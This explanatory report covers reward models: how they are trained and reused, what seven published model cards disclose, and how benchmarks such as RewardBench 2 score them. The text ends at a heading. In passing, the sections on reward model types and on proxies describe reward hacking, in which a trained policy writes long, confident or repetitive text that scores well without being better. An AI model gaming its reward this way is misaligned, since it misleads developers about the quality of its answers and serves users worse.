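# What a Reward Model Release Should Disclose

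## What is a reward model, and why do others reuse it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, usually a single number, that should be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use these scores to train their models, most famously in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first version of ChatGPT. RLHF exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score new text.

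Companies and research groups publish the weights (learned parameters) of many reward models, and other teams download them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models in *RewardBench 2*, including some they had trained.

### How developers make one

Collecting preference data starts with a set of prompts. One or more language models write several responses to each prompt, and a judge compares two of them. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the one that explains the physics. The two responses, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", form a preference pair.

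The judge can be a paid annotator, a visitor to a public chatbot site or another language model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that a single human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from models are consistent but share systematic biases.

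Developers then fit the reward model to the pairs. They usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number. To connect these numbers with the judgements they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

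Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $r_\theta$ is the score from a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training searches for the parameters that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

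Suppose response A scores 3 and response B scores 1. The difference is 2, and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so the model implies an 88% chance that a judge prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 2.13, and the correction to the score gap is about seven times as strong. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference at 2, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. A score therefore means nothing by itself. The added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The loss therefore places no direct constraint on how the score of a poem compares with the score of a computer program.

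Developers vary this recipe in ways that affect what the scores mean. Some annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, for example on a five-point scale, but most developers discard that information. According to Lambert, Meta added preference strength to the loss for its Llama 2 models as a required margin between the two scores, then dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

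### The main types

The model just described is a scalar reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) places it among the "discriminative" types and distinguishes it from several others.

- A generative reward model is a language model that writes a rationale before its verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's language models, receives a conversation and two candidate responses, works through the strengths and weaknesses of each in writing, and then outputs a helpfulness score for each and a ranking.
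- A multi-attribute reward model returns separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. A fixed or learned weighting combines them, and in some designs the weights depend on the prompt.
- A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Its counterpart, the outcome reward model, estimates whether the final answer is correct, so it can reward a right answer that rests on a wrong argument.

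Opinions differ on whether generative reward models are better than scalar ones. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA report, cites several studies for the view that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and so lower the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy (the language model in training) raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. Lambert observes that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks. Both can be true, because a benchmark uses a fixed set of responses and reward hacking appears only once a policy trains against the scores.

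### What downstream teams do with a published reward model

The most obvious reason to reuse a reward model is cost. Collecting human preferences well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and it requires detailed instructions for annotators and usually a contract with a data vendor. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Many teams therefore start from labels written by language models, or from another team's reward model.

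In RLHF, the policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The loop runs for thousands of batches or more. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

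where $\pi$ is the policy, $D$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into text that scores well and reads as nonsense.

In best-of-N sampling, a team draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the top one, without changing the policy's parameters. If the team then fine-tunes the policy on the top responses, the procedure is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions of rejection sampling draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

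Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model during training at all. It adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_c) - s_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with each score replaced by $s_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the response is under the policy $\pi_\theta$ than under the frozen copy. A published reward model is used one step earlier, to label the training data. The team samples responses from its own policy, scores them with the reward model, and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen and the lower-scoring one as rejected. In the basic method, these labels don't record the size of the gap, so a pair whose scores differ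 by 0.1 is treated the same as a pair whose scores differ by 5.

Teams also use reward models to filter data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, for the chat portion of the training set, NVIDIA's team sampled several responses to each prompt from GLM-5, another developer's model, and used a generative reward model to select the best. Keeping the best response to each prompt is safer than keeping the highest-scoring responses across the whole collection, because the Bradley-Terry fit does not guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts. In a worked example of Lambert's, with five prompts and four responses each, keeping the highest scores overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another.

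### How hard each use presses on the scores

Filtering and pair labelling apply the reward model to responses that already exist. A wrong score produces one bad training example or one flipped label, and many good labels reduce its effect unless the errors are all biased in the same direction. Some variants of DPO generate and label new responses throughout training, which gives the policy more opportunity to learn the reward model's mistakes.

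Best-of-N sampling is more exposed to the reward model's errors, because choosing the highest score favours responses that the model overrates, and the effect grows with N. The effect is limited because the policy has to produce a response before it can be chosen, so best-of-16 can make no response more than sixteen times as likely as it was before. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses $\log N - (N-1)/N$ as an upper bound on the KL divergence from the original policy, which comes to about 0.6 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this bound, which many papers treat as the exact value, can be far too high. In one constructed case, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7, however large N becomes.

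RLHF has no such ceiling. For the objective given above, Lambert derives the policy that training would reach if it succeeded perfectly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 2, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ makes the higher-scoring one about 7.4 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 485 million. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, but Lambert notes that they typically move the policy much further, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N does. During training, the policy also begins to produce kinds of text that no annotator compared.

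What a user needs to know about a reward model depends on how they use it. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes nothing. In RLHF, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a team that swaps one reward model for another without checking the scale may accidentally weaken its own penalty. The spread of scores over the policy's own responses also affects how fast the policy learns. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models, so the top entry on a leaderboard may be the wrong choice for a given team. A team that filters data mainly needs to know whether the reward model correctly ranks the kinds of responses in its collection.

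### A proxy for what people want

The true reward is the quality the developer cares about, such as whether answers are correct, safe and useful to readers. No one can compute it, so the reward model's score serves as a measurable proxy that agrees with the true reward in many cases but not all.

The gap has several causes. The reward model may be unable to represent the annotators' preferences exactly, and it learns from a finite sample of them. The annotators work in a controlled setting and may not want the same things as the eventual users. Lambert describes two typical results: policies that write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and policies that repeat rare words because of numerical quirks in the reward model. The policy's scores improve on new prompts too, so this differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly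 on new examples of the same task. But the higher scores stop reflecting better responses, and past some point responses get worse as scores rise, which is called overoptimization.

Someone who downloads a reward model can run it on any text and look at the scores, but cannot tell from the weights who labelled the data, what instructions the annotators had, or which models wrote the responses. For the generative reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA started from Qwen3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on its own human preference dataset, HelpSteer3, votes from a public chatbot comparison site, and synthetic safety data. The report lists these sources, which readers could not have recovered from the parameters.

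The scores also don't show how far people disagreed. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry fit scores A about 0.4 points higher, whether every annotator found the choice close or two groups held firm and opposite views.

### Reward models beside checkers and rubrics in 2026

Much of the reinforcement learning in current language models no longer uses a classic reward model. For mathematics and code, developers use automatic checkers, which compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a large training stage of this sort that extends to office work, search and even chat. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that checkers are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can verify, while preference reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque.

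Rubric graders fall between them. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a language model grades the response against each. In an example that Lambert reprints, a prompt requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition, and the criteria include listing exactly five and organising the response clearly. People can inspect these criteria in a way that they can't inspect a scalar score. The grader still has to apply them correctly, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that rubric rewards depend strongly on the grader's quality.

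Leading developers combine these tools differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped scalar reward models. It uses rule-based checkers and tests for tasks that are easy to verify, and a rubric-guided generative reward model for the rest. The policy itself serves as that generative reward model, so there is no separate one to download. NVIDIA still uses a separate reward model. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), RLHF remains the main method for training the specialist model that teaches chat skills to the final system. A new generative reward model compares each response with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 and scores it on separate rubrics, and the mean of those scores is the training signal.

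## What do released reward models disclose today?

Developers who publish a reward model usually put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, along with a page called a model card that describes the model and how to run it. Someone who wants to know whose judgements the model learned, or where it fails, will normally check the card first. Seven releases from 2024 to 2026 give an idea of what they will find.

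Two of the models come from Skywork, an AI team at the Chinese company Kunlun, which published Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 in 2024 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in 2025. Two more are from NVIDIA: *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, from 2024, and the generative reward model (GenRM) that NVIDIA (2026) used in training Nemotron 3 Ultra. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, released a set of reward models with the RewardBench 2 benchmark, including the one in *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2*. LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* describes a multi-attribute model that also estimates its own uncertainty. One developer built the last and smallest model, EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, in 2026 for an evaluation platform.

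The sample is small and hand-picked, so the counts below describe only these seven releases. A dash means the card has no entry of that kind.

| Release | Base model | Training data named | Data published | Who labelled it | Benchmark scores | Length or style tests | Calibration | Robustness tests | Intended use | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Yes, with sources | Yes | – | RewardBench | – | – | – | Commercial use allowed; some uses barred | General disclaimer |
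| NVIDIA 70B, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | Yes | Humans | RewardBench | – | – | Adversarial subsets of RewardBench | Rating the last reply in an English conversation | Weak category explained; scores not comparable across prompts |
| LxzGordon URM, 2024 | Skywork's first 8B reward model | HelpSteer2, Skywork 80K v0.1 | Yes | – | Chart only | – | Uncertainty estimate | – | – | – |
| Ai2 RM-RB2, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 mixture, Skywork 80K v0.2 | Yes | – | RewardBench 2, 18 runs | – | – | – | Research and education | – |
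| Skywork V2, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Size only | – | "Human-LLM" pipeline | Seven benchmarks | – | – | – | "Most use cases" | – |
| NVIDIA GenRM, 2026 | Early Nemotron 3 Ultra | Update of an earlier dataset | Earlier version only | People and models, no breakdown | Test suites described in general terms | – | – | – | Judging responses, commercially or not | – |
| EvalForge DeBERTa, 2026 | DeBERTa-v3-base | UltraFeedback | Yes | A language model | Own test split, RewardBench 2 | Bias stated, not measured | Fitted temperature | Tests on unfamiliar data | Ranking answers to one prompt | Length bias, poor transfer, 512-token limit |

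### Which fields developers fill in

All seven cards name the base model, six name at least some of the preference data, and five include tables of scores. Hugging Face's metadata header has fields for the base model and the datasets, which probably helps. Other cards can lack even basic information. A Hugging Face staff member, nielsr, opened a request to add a description, links to the paper and code, and a usage example to another team's reward model card.

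The columns with the fewest entries are those on how the scores behave. No developer in the sample measured how much the reward changes when a response gets longer or better formatted but its content stays the same. Only EvalForge's developer fitted a conversion from score differences to probabilities. LxzGordon's model produces an uncertainty estimate, but the sample code on its model card prints only the score.

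The labelling column also contains little information. NVIDIA's entry for its 70B model is the single word "Human". None of the seven cards gives the number of annotators, their instructions or how often they agreed with each other. Developers may have done this work even where a field is empty, and some of it may be in a paper, but someone choosing a model from its card can't tell.

A long model card can still disclose little about the reward modelling data. The card for NVIDIA's 2026 GenRM lists 226 datasets holding 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly all of them for the underlying language model. NVIDIA describes the reward modelling data in two sentences, as an updated version of a dataset it had already released, and says it planned to release the update. The card explains the model's output more fully. Each response gets a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the pair gets a ranking score from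 1 (the first response is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). The card defines every step on the ranking scale in words.

### A card with little beyond rankings

Skywork's V2 card is mostly a results table. It compares the eight V2 models with earlier reward models and general chat models on seven benchmarks, and the recommended 8B model averages 85.8. Skywork says that a "human-LLM synergistic pipeline" curated the 26 million preference pairs used for training, but the card doesn't name any dataset or explain what the humans did. The card for the 2024 predecessor, which scored lower, listed every source, gave the rules for selecting examples, and linked to 4,957 pairs that Skywork removed because they overlapped with benchmark prompts.

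The card does advise users to keep conversations under 16,384 tokens and leave out system prompts. It also warns that the variant with the highest average in the table, 88.6, is experimental and recommended only for research or other non-production purposes. Skywork trained that variant on all 40 million pairs, after flipping the labels on about a third of them.

The sample code shows that some information about the scores is missing. Both Skywork cards use the same arithmetic problem, with one correct and one incorrect answer, and list the scores a user should expect.

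| Model | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, 27B | 0.56 | −8.50 | 9.1 |
| Skywork v0.2, 8B | 13.69 | −9.19 | 22.9 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 23.00 | 3.59 | 19.4 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 19.4 implies that a judge would prefer the incorrect answer about once in 270 million comparisons. Neither card helps a user decide whether to believe that. In RLHF, if this pair is typical, a team that replaced the 27B model with the smaller v0.2 model and kept $\beta$ unchanged would more than halve the effective KL penalty. But one pair is very weak evidence about the overall scale. A published spread of scores over a few hundred ordinary prompts would establish it, and no card in the sample has one.

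### A weak model with a good card

EvalForge's reward model has 184 million parameters, and its developer trained it on one consumer graphics card. The training data was 60,700 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model judged the responses. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the model picks the preferred response 70.3% of the time, compared with 60.1% for an older public model more than twice its size.

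The developer reports a ten-point lead over a larger rival on UltraFeedback but explains that the comparison is unfair, because the rival was trained on different data and UltraFeedback is in distribution only for the new model. The new model did poorly on two other tests. In 15 blind comparisons by one person, it agreed with the person six times, which the developer correctly describes as indistinguishable from chance. On RewardBench 2 it averaged 25.3, where random guessing gets 25 in five of the six domains, and the older model scored 32.0. The model card advises anyone who needs a general-purpose reward model to choose a different one.

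The developer also describes its failures. One training run collapsed to chance accuracy at a higher learning rate, and another crashed after eight and a half hours. An audit then found that the platform was scoring text of up to 1,024 tokens with a model trained on a limit of 512. In 39% of test pairs, at least one side exceeded 512 tokens. The measured effect on accuracy was only 0.2 points, but few users would have discovered the mismatch. The developer fixed it by storing the limit in the configuration file, next to the calibration constant, so that both are distributed with the weights.

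The card still has gaps. It attributes a bias towards long, elaborate answers to the UltraFeedback data but gives no measurement of that bias in this model. It gives the fitted calibration constant but not how well the resulting probabilities match observed frequencies. A hobby project also has less to lose by being candid than a company competing for first place. Even so, the card shows that one person with little computing power can fill in most of the columns.

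### What more detailed results reveal

Ai2's card has no section on failures, but it reports the results of 18 training runs on the same base model, which no other card in the sample does. Overall scores on RewardBench 2 range from 62.1 to 72.8, and the headline model has the highest. Choosing the best run by its test score makes that score somewhat overstate the model's quality, but readers can at least see how the other runs scored.

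Some of the runs are listed with the same training data, learning rate and number of passes over the data. Three such runs on the Tülu data scored 69.4, 67.5 and 65.7. Three on the combined data differed by 1.1 points overall, but by 5 points in the domain that tests precise instruction following. When developers publish a single run, readers can't tell a real improvement from this kind of variation. On Skywork's 2024 leaderboard, which uses the older RewardBench, first and second place are 0.2 points apart.

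The runs also show how the choice of data affects a model's strengths. With the same learning rate and one pass, the model trained on Skywork's data scored 62.5 on factuality and 92.3 in a domain called Focus. The best comparable run on the Tülu data scored 75.4 and 76.2. Their overall scores were almost equal, 70.5 and 69.4, so a user who saw only those would miss these large differences.

NVIDIA also tried to explain a weak result on the card for its 70B model. The model came first on RewardBench overall, with 94.1, but scored 85.7 in the difficult chat category, against 91.4 for a Skywork model. NVIDIA split the category by who had supplied the correct answers. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other where humans had supplied them, but NVIDIA's trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had. NVIDIA's explanation is that Skywork's training data included labels from GPT-4, so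 the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences. The pattern fits, but the models also differ in size and base model, and NVIDIA had an interest in this explanation. Skywork's 2024 card names the dataset in question but not who labelled it, so NVIDIA's card is more informative on this point.

NVIDIA also gives results for a policy it trained against the 70B reward model, including a score of 85.0 on Arena Hard, an automatic test of chat quality. These results are closer to what someone reusing the reward model wants to know than any ranking accuracy. But the card doesn't give results for the same policy trained against a different reward model, so the reward model's contribution is unclear.

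### Shared ancestors

Four of the seven reward models depend on HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's human-labelled dataset. NVIDIA's 70B model and LxzGordon's model use it directly. Skywork included a sample of it in its 2024 collection, and Ai2 trained on that collection. If two of these models give a response similar scores, both scores may therefore reflect the same annotators' judgement.

Earlier reward models also influence later ones. Skywork used scores from ArmoRM, another team's reward model, to choose many of the examples in its 2024 collection, and filtered the safety data with its own reward model. LxzGordon then built URM from a Skywork reward model and the first version of the Skywork data, which still contained the 4,957 overlapping pairs that were later removed. The URM card names both the model and the dataset but doesn't mention the overlap. Its page showed about 62,000 downloads in a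 month.

### What is only in the paper

Some of the missing information is published elsewhere. The paper that accompanies Skywork V2 names the full data pool, SynPref-40M, and explains that people supplied verified annotations, which language models used as guidance to curate the rest of the data automatically. Both facts would fit in one sentence on the model card.

Ai2's paper contains information that is missing from the model card and affects which model a team should choose. Ai2 notes on the card that it used its 70 released checkpoints to relate benchmark scores to results in RLHF and best-of-N sampling, but the card includes only the benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues warn that RLHF can go badly when the policy and the reward model come from different base models, but that warning is in the paper, where someone sorting cards by score won't see it.

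NVIDIA refers readers of the GenRM card to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* for training details and to separate "subcards" for bias and privacy. It also has two cards for the 70B model, so users of the same model can start with different information. *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*, the card for users of NVIDIA's hosted service, gives the size of the training set (37,120 prompt-response pairs) but omits the other card's benchmark results and its warning against comparing scores across prompts.

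### Reward models inside closed laboratories

The developers of all seven models released the weights, so outsiders can at least test them. Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep the reward model behind it private. Lambert objected to this in *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a 2023 post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He called the reward model the one part of the RLHF pipeline that researchers had never had substantive access to, and asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let them query one through an API.

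Lambert argued mainly that the reward model filters everything a chatbot learns to say. If a chatbot gives inconsistent moral advice, for example, its reward model probably scores such advice inconsistently, and researchers could check that directly. He also expected companies to start training on users' behaviour, such as closing the tab halfway through a response or clicking to regenerate it. A model fitted to those signals would predict engagement, which can differ from what people say they want, and outsiders could not tell which one a company was rewarding. Lambert offered no evidence that any company was training on such signals.

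Lambert guessed that companies were secretive because they thought nobody would use a reward model API, or because they feared it would help competitors copy their models. He thought the second risk was smaller than it looked, because developers were already training on the outputs of GPT-4 and Claude. But scores from a private reward model would give a competitor a training signal that chatbot outputs don't contain, which weakens his argument. Access to scores also wouldn't reveal how the data was labelled, so a company would still have to document its annotators and their instructions.

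A comparison on the model card for NVIDIA's 70B reward model gives a rough picture of disclosure in October 2024. NVIDIA compared 13 models on RewardBench and marked the training data of five as "not disclosed" and of three as "not fully disclosed". The first group included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are general chat models acting as judges, so their entries don't describe the companies' internal reward models. The comparison is also too old to show what the laboratories' current system cards, the reports they publish with new models, disclose about reward models.

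### What producers and reusers want documented

The gaps in open releases need a different explanation, since these developers chose to publish. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub. They searched the metadata of 505,277 models for publishers and 169,314 applications that import a Hugging Face model for users, then emailed those with public addresses in April and May 2026. About 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users took part. The survey covers language models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

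Only 22% of producers said they fully document more than 80% of their models. About two-thirds said that time pressure always or often prevents complete documentation, and roughly 40% said the same of the technical difficulty of capturing every detail. Fewer cited the lack of a clear standard for what to include (28%) or competitive concerns (13%). Producers may be reluctant to admit to commercial secrecy in a survey, but if their answers are roughly honest, a short, specific template would help more of them than an appeal to openness.

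More reusers rated documentation as critical when choosing a model (37.5%) than benchmark results (26.4%). The reward model cards above emphasise benchmark results over documentation. Incomplete or unclear documentation was one of the three main worries about reuse for 31.6% of reusers and 18% of producers. Among possible reforms, reusers favoured a mandatory model card template and disclosure of the models and data that a release depends on, while producers preferred standard names and version numbers.

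Ajibode and colleagues also report that producers and reusers differ significantly on where to put 16 of 20 kinds of information. For example, 65% of producers put evaluation results in the README file, while the largest group of reusers, 37.7%, look for them in the model card. On Hugging Face the model card is the README file, so some of this disagreement may be about names. The disagreement about training settings is more convincing, because 67.5% of producers describe them in the README, while 42% of reusers expect a separate configuration file that they can run.

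The survey contains some evidence that reusers can tolerate poor documentation. Only 8.6% called model selection hard, and 40% found it easy. Ajibode and colleagues attribute this to workarounds: people search other sites, run small experiments, or give up and switch to another model. These methods work less well for reward models than for chatbots. A developer can read a chatbot's answers in an afternoon, but some of a reward model's flaws appear only after a policy has trained against it, when the team has already paid for the training run. Reusers' most common worry, which 42.1% put in their top three, was performance that doesn't match the developer's claims.

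## What do reward model benchmarks measure?

Benchmark scores are the most detailed entry on many reward model cards. In the main benchmarks, each item has a prompt, two or more responses and a label for the best one. The usual metric is accuracy, the share of items on which the reward model scores the labeled response highest. The benchmarks differ in where the responses come from and in who or what chose the best one.

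### Pairs with a known flaw

Ai2's *RewardBench*, from 2024, was the first of these benchmarks. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gets 50%. Many of the rejected responses have a definite flaw, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Other pairs compare a strong language model's response with a weak one's. In the easiest chat subset, the chosen texts average 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646 (prompt included), so a rule that always picked the longer text would do well there.

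RM-Bench, also from 2024, draws on the same prompts, but the errors in its rejected responses are subtler. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of bias in reward models, divides RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts into 529 on mathematics, 441 on safety, 228 on code and 129 on general chat. In the chat items, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response, and the rejected one is the same text with factual errors inserted. Code responses are checked with unit tests, and mathematics responses against known answers. In 157 of the safety items, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, like a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the correct response answers it. RM-Bench also varies the length and style of the responses, so a short correct answer can be paired with a long, polished wrong one.

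### Judges, voters and repeated samples

RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios. According to Malik and colleagues, its prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and a language model judges which responses are better. Besides pairs of responses, RMB has best-of-N items, which are harder because the reward model must rank the best response above several others. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own reward model got 80.8% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 65.7% of the best-of-N items.

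*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) argues that labels from language models introduce bias, and that artificial errors don't resemble the ones a reward model encounters during training. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses neither.

One part of PPE consists of 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages. Accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with the vote, ignoring ties. Because each label is one person's vote, some labels are noise, and no reward model could reach 100%. PPE also uses the reward model to rank the 20 language models that wrote the responses, and measures how well that ranking correlates with the voters' ranking. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary from LMArena,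 the organisation behind the site, suggests that accuracy may matter more for training and rank correlation more for comparing language models.

The other part uses prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. A language model answered each prompt 32 times, and the test's checker marked every answer right or wrong. Frick and colleagues discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, and kept 2,555. All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same language model, as they would in RLHF, so a reward model can't score well by identifying which answers came from a stronger model.

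Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an NVIDIA model listed at 92.2 on RewardBench, scored the correct program higher than an incorrect one 49% of the time, no better than chance.

### Two RewardBench 2 items, scored by hand

Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder by giving most items one correct response and three incorrect ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users.

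| Domain | Prompts | The correct response | How the developers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then people |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote among model answers, then people |
| Safety | 450 | Declines the request | GPT-4o with rubrics, then people |
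| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several right answers | People |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. One instruction-following prompt therefore counts as much as three Focus prompts.

In one Math item, the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response says it is acute and scalene. The other three say it is obtuse, two of them reasoning that 80° is more than 90°. Suppose a reward model gives the correct response 4.1 and the others 3.9, 2.0 and 1.5. The model earns the full point, as it would if the others had scored −10. If the 3.9 were 4.2, the model would earn nothing, even though it would still rank the correct response above two of the three wrong ones.

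This rule lowers scores even when a reward model is just as accurate on individual comparisons. A model that got each comparison right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right in only 73% of items. Real errors are not independent, but the rule probably explains part of why leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

The Ties domain has a different rule. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The score combines two tests. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the right ones. If the margin runs from the lowest right answer to the highest wrong one, the second condition is

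$$\min_{\text{right}} r - \max_{\text{wrong}} r \;>\; \max_{\text{right}} r - \min_{\text{right}} r$$

Here are invented scores from three reward models for three right answers and one wrong one:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Margin | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | Passes both tests |
| B | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.6 | Passes only the ranking test |
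| C | 5.0 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 | Fails both tests |

An ordinary accuracy test would rate A and B as equally good, but they would train different policies. Under the RLHF formula with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises the odds of "red" over "violet" by a factor of 1.8 for A and about 100 for B, so a policy trained with B would name the same colour almost every time.

### Leading scores in 2026

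The table uses two comparisons, one by Wang and colleagues (2026) and one from *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The older RewardBench figure comes from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the Skywork team's report on its own models.

| Benchmark | Chance | Highest score | Reward model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 96.8 | Unreleased Skywork 27B, 2024 | Liu and colleagues |
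| RM-Bench | 50 | 92.8 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Chen and colleagues |
| RMB, pairs | 50 | 81.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Wang and colleagues |
| PPE, human votes | 50 | 70.6 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Wang and colleagues |
| PPE, checkable answers | 50 | 75.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Wang and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 | 25 | 85.0 | Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | Chen and colleagues |

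These are the highest scores in those publications for reward models that got no extra evidence about individual items, but they may not be the highest reported anywhere. Wang and colleagues left out the Skywork model that leads on RM-Bench, so the best results on RMB and PPE are probably higher.

Skill-RM is a general language model that consults rubrics and checklists and can run code before it gives a verdict. The same language model scores 81.1 on RewardBench 2 without those resources, while Skill-RM reaches 86.0 with extra evidence for each item. Chen and colleagues compiled the resources partly from benchmark documentation, so some of the gain may come from information about how such tests define a good answer.

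Skywork's 8B model scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, 0.9 points behind Skill-RM. If each item is an independent pass or fail, an overall score at this level has a standard error of about 1.1 points, mostly because three of the domains have fewer than 200 prompts each. The gap is too small to show which reward model is better.

### Saturation and conflicting results

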